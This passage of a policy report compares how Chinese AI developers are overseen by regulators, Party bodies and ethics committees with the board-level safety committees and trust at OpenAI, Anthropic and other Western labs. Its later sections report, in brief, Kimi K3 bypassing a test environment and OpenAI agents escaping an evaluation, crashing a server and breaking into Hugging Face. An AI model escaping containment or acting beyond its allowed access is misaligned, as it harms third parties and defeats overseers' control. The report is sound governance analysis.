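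The visits could still have been useful. Engineers may speak more freely to a friendly committee than to a regulator. The committee also planned to publish its findings at its November 2026 summit and every year after that, which might show whether safety work at these companies is improving. But the host companies help to lead the committee, so the visits were more like study tours than audits.

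### Supervision or industrial policy?

These arrangements may give the state a regular way to get information from companies and put pressure on them. The platform companies report to the science ministry each year, and companies meet officials at alliance and conference events. In July 2025 officials from three CAC bureaus discussed AI regulation with representatives of more than 50 companies, including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, according to China Daily (2025). A company can hardly ignore a request from a body that its own regulator organises, so officials might be able to raise a concern at such a meeting and have the company act on it without a formal order.

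However, Qualcomm, IBM and Nokia's research arm also attended the July meeting, and regulators in many countries hold similar events, so such meetings do not show that the platform companies are under special supervision.

The evidence is stronger for the other possibility, that this is mainly industrial policy and the supervised companies help write the rules. The ministry chose companies for their technical strength and gave them tasks that would spread AI through the economy. Managers of existing platforms could help judge new applicants. Company executives sit on the standards committee, and companies wrote their own promises, which nobody enforces. Even the alliance's official guidance is mostly about growth. At its plenary meeting in February 2026, an industry ministry official called manufacturing the "main battlefield" for AI, according to GMT8 Press' *The 16th plenary meeting of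 the Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026).

The two explanations are partly compatible, since a company that helps write a standard also tells officials a good deal about its technology. But there is no known case in which officials used information from a platform's annual report, an alliance meeting or a committee visit to delay or alter an AI model, though private pressure may leave no public record, as with Party committees. The formal duties in this system concern openness, research and growth, so officials who relied on them would learn little about a model's dangers.

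### The list in 2026

The platform scheme still formally exists, and China Laws Portal, an online legal database, listed the Ministry of Science and Technology's guidelines as valid in May 2025. But the list of platforms has little bearing on which companies build China's most capable models. Its fields date from before the rise of large language models, and none is general-purpose AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance were never on it. Alibaba was listed for smart cities, not for its Qwen models. China had more than 6,600 AI companies by June 2026, according to China Daily (2026), and only 15 ever became national platforms.

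No single list has taken its place. The Jamestown Foundation describes a broader approach that Chinese leaders call the "new national system", in which the state mobilises ministries, companies and research institutes around national goals. Xi Jinping called for applying it to AI in April 2025, and the industry ministry drew up a plan that June. The plan covers computing power, large models, standards, funding for AI firms, and risk controls at each stage of development.

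DeepSeek is the clearest example of how companies now gain official favour. In 2025 state media singled it out as an example of the innovative firms that could receive strategic financing and policy support. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference summit displayed open-source models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). DeepSeek received this attention without having to apply for a title or submit an annual report on a platform.

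Jamestown forecast that companies like DeepSeek would take on obligations in return, such as sharing data and coordinating their research with state priorities. DeepSeek's October 2026 funding round fits that forecast poorly, because state investors accepted indirect stakes without voting rights. The state has other means of control, including a compulsory filing system for public AI services, which covers far more companies than the platform scheme ever did.

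The science ministry, the industry ministry, the CAC and the security services all have some responsibility for AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that none of them has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

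## What has been overseen in Chinese AI firms, and by whom

Government agencies enforce China's binding rules on AI and have carried out nearly all the known interventions in technology firms. Few are attributed to Party committees or state-appointed directors. Most interventions concerned what people could read, where data went or how a company lent money. None is publicly known to have concerned a model's dangerous capabilities.

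### Registration before launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as in practice any popular chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

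The duty to register applies to the service, not the model behind it. Companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt. A lab can therefore train a very capable model and let its own staff use it without registering anything.

A provider applies through its provincial cyberspace administration, which checks the application before the national CAC does. The provider submits its safety assessment report, terms of service, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. After launch, it has to remove illegal output, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report the problem. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

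The national cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment in a 2024 technical document, which a national standard replaced in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the state and damaging national unity. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. Developers need at least 2,000 test questions. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

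The document also tells developers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that CAC officials also tested the models, with many questions about politics. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time. The reason was unclear, so the company asked its peers and guessed what to change. The process took months.

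The registry held 748 services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By then, local offices had registered another 955 apps and features that only call a model already on the list. Every app must show its users the model's name and registration number. The public can therefore see that the CAC has accepted a service, but the CAC does not publish the test results or name the applicants it turned down.

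Since 2022 companies have had to file certain recommendation algorithms with the CAC, and since 2023 the same has applied to deepfakes and other synthetic media, according to the law firm Han Kun's overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). The company describes the algorithm's type and purpose and submits its own risk assessment. The 2022 rules also ban unreasonable price discrimination between customers and let users switch off personalised recommendations.

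Rules on AI companions, covering privacy, emotional dependence and ethics review, took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC issued them jointly with four other bodies, including the police ministry and the market regulator, as 法治日报's *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026) reports. One companion service completed registration in September or October.

### Ethics committees inside firms

Some developers must also review their own research. In September 2023 the science ministry and nine other ministries issued trial measures on ethics review, according to a note on *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies working in AI, the life sciences or medicine must set up an ethics committee if their research touches on sensitive ethical questions.

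In April, Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that ten government bodies, led by the industry ministry, had followed with trial measures specifically for AI. They apply to AI research and development in China that may create risks for human dignity, public order, health or the environment. The company must provide its committee with staff, an office and money, and protect the committee's independence. Its members must include experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law.

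The head of a project applies to the committee before starting work. The application describes the algorithm, data sources, test methods and intended users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members must attend the meeting. They consider fairness, privacy, transparency and whether people can control the system and step in when it goes wrong. The committee then has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. The applicant can appeal within three working days. The committee reviews approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

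On paper, a private firm's ethics committee can stop a research project, which its Party committee cannot do. There is no public record of an ethics committee using that power against a large model. The company appoints the committee and pays for it, so a member who blocks an important model has to oppose their employer. Small firms can instead hire an outside service centre, which may be more independent but still depends on fees from the firms it reviews.

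Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a newsletter analysis, describes a system in which institutions mainly review themselves. The government also requires a group of experts to review the decision of the institution's ethics committee for three kinds of work: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can mobilise society or steer public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where they could endanger safety or health. The committee must review these projects again every six months. A central ministry organises the experts for firms owned by the central government, and a provincial department does so for other firms.

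Outside experts may not need to carry out this second check if a project already goes through registration as a generative AI service and the registration covers ethics. The makers of China's best-known chatbots could therefore avoid the outside review that seems most relevant to them. The CAC's test would then be the only outside check, and most of it is about content.

Each company registers its committee on a national platform and files an annual report there. It does not have to publish the registration or the report, so outsiders cannot easily tell which developers have a working committee. The measures give Party organisations no role. They contain no penalties of their own and refer instead to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and science.

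The system is also very new. In May the industry ministry launched a pilot in regions that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). In late August it was still organising trials in several cities, according to 新京报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). The ministry named algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the growing risks behind the pilot. The introduction to CSET's translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes a broader purpose, in which committees confirm that a technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party.

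### The case record

The table sorts the best-documented interventions by the harm that most concerned officials. ByteDance, Ant and DiDi were not developing public chatbots when officials intervened. The cases since 2025 involve AI products.

| Harm | Date and company | Trigger | Who acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political and moral content | April 2018, ByteDance | Vulgar material on its Neihan Duanzi app | Broadcasting regulator | Permanent closure of the app |
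| Financial risk | November 2020, Ant | Founder's speech and fast-growing lending | Four financial regulators, Shanghai exchange | Listing halted, company restructured |
| Data security | July 2021, DiDi | New York share sale | CAC | $1.2 billion fine |
| Data security | May 2025, Zhipu and Moonshot | Excessive collection of personal data by their chatbot apps | A cybersecurity centre linked to the police ministry | Public naming |
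| Data security | September 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot | Report by Anthropic | CAC | Inquiry open, no penalty as of 22 September |
| Consumer harm | April to June 2025, many small AI products | Unregistered services, "undressing" and face-swapping tools | CAC | Action against more than 3,500 products |
| Consumer harm | September 2025, Alien Chat | Sexual conversations on a companion app | Shanghai court | Prison sentences for two developers, who appealed |
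| Dangerous capabilities | None known | | | |

No public evidence shows that a Party committee or a state-appointed director started or decided any of these cases, though either may have passed on information privately.

### Neihan Duanzi and political content

On 10 April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to permanently close Neihan Duanzi, its app for sharing jokes and short videos. The official reason was vulgar content that pointed people in the wrong direction. Fans of the app had formed a community away from it, with car stickers and a code of horn signals, and some observers suspected that this worried officials more than the jokes did. The day before the order, app stores had begun a three-week suspension of Toutiao, ByteDance's news app.

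ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology early the next morning. He wrote that the app's content had been out of step with socialist core values and blamed himself for giving the company too little guidance. He promised to strengthen Party building, teach staff the Party's political line and work more closely with official media. He said the company would also expand its content review team from 6,000 people to 10,000.

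ByteDance had had a Party committee since 2017. If the committee had objected to the app, its objection had not been enough to change it. After the regulator acted from outside the company, Zhang, the founder, offered to strengthen the Party's existing position inside it. This fits Ma's finding that firms use Party building partly to show loyalty, but it is weaker evidence that a Party committee can prevent a problem. The state agreed to buy its golden share in ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary more than a year later.

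Party members have a clearer role in everyday moderation, as at Weibo and in NetEase's content patrol team. Deleting posts routinely does not produce a documented case, so the record of interventions understates this kind of influence.

For chatbots, control over political content now happens before launch. In 2023, observers predicted that censorship would hold back Baidu's Ernie Bot. Tests by journalists and researchers soon confirmed that it limited the chatbot's answers, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026). Censorship has not stopped DeepSeek and other Chinese developers from building models that compete abroad.

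### Ant and financial risk

Ant's share sale, worth more than $34 billion, would have been the world's largest. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the company, gave a speech in Shanghai in which he compared Chinese banks to pawnshops and criticised financial regulators. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned him and two Ant executives. Draft rules published the same day would have made online lenders supply at least 30% of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. Only about 2% of the loans Ant arranged were on its own books. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing there on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, and the Hong Kong listing stopped too.

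The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping personally made the decision to halt Ant's stock market listing. Ant then had to reorganise under the central bank's supervision, and Jack Ma gave up control in January 2023. That July the authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan, or $985 million, for violations including failures of consumer protection and corporate governance.

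The regulators had a real financial concern, because banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted. But they had known about Ant's business model for years and acted nine days after the speech, so the speech very likely played some part.

In either case, the pressure came from regulators and probably from the top of the Party. Ant's own Party committee played no visible part. Ant's state investors, including the national pension fund, stood to gain from the listing. A state shareholder can want a company to grow as much as any private investor does, so it is a doubtful source of restraint.

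### DeepSeek, Moonshot and user data

The most recent case involves two leading AI developers. It began on 10 September 2026, when Anthropic, an American competitor that makes the Claude models, accused seven Chinese companies of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude and collecting its answers. Developers can use such answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. The seven were Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

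Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges in all. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) lists more than 151 million for Alibaba, about 23 million for Moonshot and more than 12 million for DeepSeek, whose exchanges all took place within 14 days in July. In one ten-day period, Moonshot's traffic came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

The CAC seems to have been concerned that Chinese users' data had gone abroad. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, described an inquiry into the routing of sensitive user data to Claude. According to Stan, the CAC summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Regulators questioned staff at both. Neither company had commented publicly by 22 September.

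The CAC did not focus on Alibaba, which had by far the most traffic. That makes sense if the CAC cared about how sensitive the leaked data was rather than how much Claude output each company had collected. Favouritism is also possible, since Alibaba is much larger than the two start-ups and has closer ties to the state, but nothing in the reporting confirms it.

The inquiry prompted other Chinese AI firms to begin their own audits, according to Rahmoune (2026), in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*. These are internal checks for data leaks and do not test what a model can do, but they show how quickly developers respond to scrutiny from the CAC.

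If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot's relay ran from May to July without anyone in China publicly objecting. Neither a Party organisation nor China Mobile, a shareholder since May, appears in the reports, and both may have been unaware of the relay.

### Consumer harm

The CAC's three-month campaign against AI misuse in 2025 mainly targeted small apps and online sellers. It covered tools that clone voices or undress people in photographs, and services that had never registered. Large developers were affected mostly through the duty to label AI-generated content, which became binding that September.

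In the Alien Chat case, a court went further and held two developers criminally responsible for what users and the chatbot wrote to each other. The app was small, but the judgment gave every maker of companion chatbots a reason to be careful. Prosecutors and judges did this without needing a Party branch or a state director inside the company.

### No known case about dangerous capabilities

In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the closed test environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating it, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a 2026 Reuters report published by The Straits Times. A month later the CAC was questioning Moonshot's staff about user data, but there is no public sign that any Chinese agency opened an inquiry into the bypass.

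The CAC may have raised the matter in private, but the two events involved the same company within weeks of each other, and the data problem was the one that led to a summons. The CAC had a data law to enforce, but no rule on how Moonshot should contain a model during testing.

### What the developers have published

Without binding tests, outsiders depend on what developers choose to release. Many Western labs have published a frontier safety framework, a document in which the lab lists dangerous capabilities, describes how it tests for them and says what it will do if a model has them. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with such a policy in December 2025. None was Chinese, although Zhipu had promised to publish one when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

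The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants tighter control of AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2025 edition gave Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. In the winter edition both received a D and Alibaba a D-minus, while the best companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, received a C-plus. The grades reward publishing, so a company that tests carefully in private scores badly. A Chinese company that meets its duties to the CAC may see little reason to write documents for foreign readers.

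In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which develops its own models, and Concordia AI published the main Chinese framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no model should cross. In an accompanying study, the laboratory tested recent models from several developers for risks such as cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and self-replication. None crossed a red line. Many crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

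The study shows that researchers in China can run such tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not have to act on the findings, because the laboratory has no authority over them.

DeepSeek published its own safety evaluation of R1 with its September 2025 *Nature* article on the model. The evaluation covered how often R1 gave harmful answers and how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These tests measure whether a model will refuse a dangerous request, but not how much it could help if it didn't refuse.

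A US government centre tested the same family of models that month and found that a newer version of R1 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but the gap is large. Foreign institutes can run such tests partly because Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The results may embarrass a developer, but the institutes cannot make it change anything.

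These assessments date from 2025, before Kimi K3 and other recent models, so developers may have published more since. The companies' plans have also changed. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be fully self-training and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. That might explain why they have signed the industry alliance's general safety commitments but have written few plans for what to do if they lose control of a model.

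### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have written about loss of control since at least September 2024, when a national standards body working under the CAC's guidance released an AI safety framework. According to The Straits Times, the framework warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses a later version that warns of AI development speeding itself up.

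These frameworks are guidance and carry no registration requirement or penalty. In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents that came closer to an instruction. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users are to keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They describe what a product should be able to do, and The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. Chinese standards do allow developers to hire outside assessors.

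Then, on 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, printed the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) under the byline Qing Yuan. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

A July commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), had been more guarded. It responded to the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test and their break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It gave arguments on both sides about loss of control, said that more and more people considered it a real risk, and blamed America's market-led policy for the incident. The November essay covered frontier models in general and did not limit the warning to American ones. It also appeared in the printed journal,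 which carries more weight than the website. Eleven days later the website repeated the warning in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently did not regard it as a slip.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, such as a burst of progress. Xi Jinping had said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", so the essay's conclusion was already official policy, even if its description of the danger was new.

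The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay about global governance. Qing Yuan gives more space to deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. The author argues that traditional methods of assessment cannot predict what advanced agents will be able to do, and recommends faster development of safety-testing tools, along with monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. The author proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay does not call for slowing AI development or assign tasks to any particular company or agency.

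Three days after the essay appeared, Xi met Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

None of this has led to a public instruction to the Party committees, state-appointed directors or state funds inside AI companies. The Party could quickly issue one through its Internet Sector Party Committees, which could ask any Party secretaries at Moonshot or DeepSeek for the results of dangerous-capability tests. The secretaries could provide results only if their companies had run such tests.

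## Board-level safety committees in Western labs

Of the best-known Western developers, only OpenAI has a committee of directors with the publicly stated power to halt a model's release. Anthropic relies mainly on a trust that elects most of its board. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have neither.

A board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the company's largest decisions. Most directors have other jobs, and the board meets only a few times a year. A committee lets a few directors study one subject closely, as audit committees do with company accounts. Managers who want to release an AI model have to explain their plans to safety committee members who did not build the model.

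### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and until 2025 the nonprofit's board controlled the company that sells ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and later joined the safety committee.

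People still disagree about how much Altman's dismissal had to do with safety. Fortune lists safety concerns among the reported reasons. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account is compatible with WilmerHale's, since directors who think someone is misinforming them about safety will lose trust in that person.

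The directors had the legal power they needed, because no shareholder could overrule them. They failed because the staff wanted Altman back and could quit. Many employees also stood to lose money, as OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. A committee that halted an important model today would face the same kind of pressure, with much more money at stake.

Some corporate lawyers object to the independence itself. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it let the company keep an independent board. After Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members could do what they liked and "couldn't easily be removed". He had assumed that nobody would copy the arrangement, until OpenAI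 did. In Bovens's terms, directors whom investors cannot remove are better placed to judge managers but are accountable to fewer people.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its four members included Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), who as chief executive was helping to review his own decisions.

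That September OpenAI reorganized the committee without him. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. OpenAI said that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company dealt with their concerns.

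The committee's powers now rest on more than OpenAI's own announcements. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control but owns only about a quarter of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who had fought the restructuring. These are the main ones for safety:

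- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can make the company reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. He attends its meetings and receives "all director information regarding safety and security", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The text that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI rules out weighing "the pecuniary interests of stockholders".
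- Within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who do not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs, free of charge.

The ban on considering profit is unusual because an ordinary board has to consider its shareholders even when it discusses safety. The Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett, quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), also found it unusual that a nonprofit with a minority stake would oversee the company, and he expected the committee to play a "pretty active role."

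Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only existential dangers (Fortune, 2025). That would include models that could help someone make weapons and chatbots that damage their users' mental health.

The committee still has two formal weaknesses. First, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders cannot tell where the committee's power ends. Second, the nonprofit's board chooses the committee's members and can presumably replace them. Until September 2026, every member of that board except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the committee blocked a model that the company's directors wanted to release, nearly the same people could change the committee's membership.

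In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second outsider, Paul Christiano, to its board and safety committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote. He also advises the US government centre that tests AI models, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He is the second committee member who can judge technical safety arguments himself, but the two outsiders remain a small minority of the nonprofit's board.

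### What the committee is known to have done

The best evidence that OpenAI's committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from nonprofit status. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions it had delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not resisted.

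Kolter testified under oath, which makes his account better evidence than a press release. But OpenAI had reason to want the court to hear that the nonprofit's oversight worked, and Kolter did not give the details outsiders would need to judge the delays. They could have been anything from a week's pause to finish a report to a three-month pause over a dangerous capability. Still, the committee asked managers to wait and they did, and no comparable case is public for a Party committee or state-appointed director at a Chinese AI developer.

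It is unclear what part the committee played in OpenAI's worst incident, in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain traces the decisions that led up to it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July the company resumed its cyber evaluations. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. The company has said only that the committee will oversee its investigation.

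The agents were still being tested, so the committee's best-known power, over releases, did not apply. The agreements with the attorneys general also let it oversee how OpenAI develops models, so it could have stepped in during June, but only if it had known about the problem. A committee that managers brief before each launch is poorly placed to catch a problem that appears months earlier in the lab.

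OpenAI was then preparing a model called Astra. The company slowed some of its training and testing as Astra neared the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy. The framework calls for development to stop at that level until safeguards are in place. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, while it was still working out what those safeguards should be, and has since released Astra. Similarly, as of September, nothing public showed whether the committee had approved the restart.

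### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders did not think that was enough. When it introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic explained that the legal form lets directors balance the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to anyone except shareholders. Anthropic therefore gave a special class of shares to the trust, an outside body whose members have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the design, calls this arrangement the company's main innovation.

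The trust's power lies in choosing directors. In October 2026 the board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reconstruction from the company's legal filings. Common shareholders elected two directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president. Investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by its trust had become a majority of the board. In May one of the four trust-appointed directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. By early October the trust had not replaced him, which left three trust-appointed directors and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks ties, so he would have decided any vote that split the two groups evenly. The trust could have regained its majority at any time by filling the seat.

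The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although Anthropic's executives picked the first group. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees who held seats in October, when one of the five seats was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says that the trust should include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four has made a career in it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by an AI newsletter writer, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

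In October 2026 Anthropic filed for a share sale and a Nasdaq listing. Under the preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), the trust keeps the right to elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors. Through a company they own together, the seven co-founders receive one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on these matters, even if Anthropic issues more stock. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share follows the public vote. The founders' vote lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

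| Shares | Holder | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Class T, one share | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| Class F, one share | Company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| Class A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote at most |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
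| Class N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders, together with employees, can overrule the trust. How easily they could do so depends partly on the trust agreement, which was still secret when loops wrote in early October.

The trust is less directly involved in decisions about individual models than OpenAI's committee is. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They must receive advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and can then ask their directors to object, but they cannot vote on a release themselves.

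Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied for most of 2025, the board did not have a separate approval vote either. The chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether a model was safe to release, and had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead. Directors who disagreed would have had to intervene on their own initiative, if necessary by threatening to remove the chief executive. There is no publicly known case of the trust removing a director or the board stopping a release.

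### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no board of its own with power over releases. Its Frontier Safety Framework refers responses to dangerous capabilities to internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, whose members are company staff. The board of Google's parent, Alphabet, sits above these councils and leaves general risk to its audit and compliance committee. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported.

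Meta's 2025 framework also leaves the decision on a risky model to senior managers. The company's board does have an independent privacy committee, which the US Federal Trade Commission required in 2019 as part of a $5 billion privacy settlement with the company, then called Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes but cannot dismiss the committee's members on his own, because removing one takes a supermajority. A regulator can therefore make a company protect its overseers from its founder, but none has required Meta to do this for AI safety.

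xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped that status the next year. It became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026. Its risk management framework puts named staff in charge of particular risks and gives no role to a safety committee of directors.

### Grading the written policies

Most of these arrangements appear in the labs' frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI compared twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each company on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, gave a quotation and a reason for every score, and weighted the results.

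OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% on board-level oversight. Naver's framework leaves the final decision on serious risks to its board or the board's risk management committee. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 10% or less.

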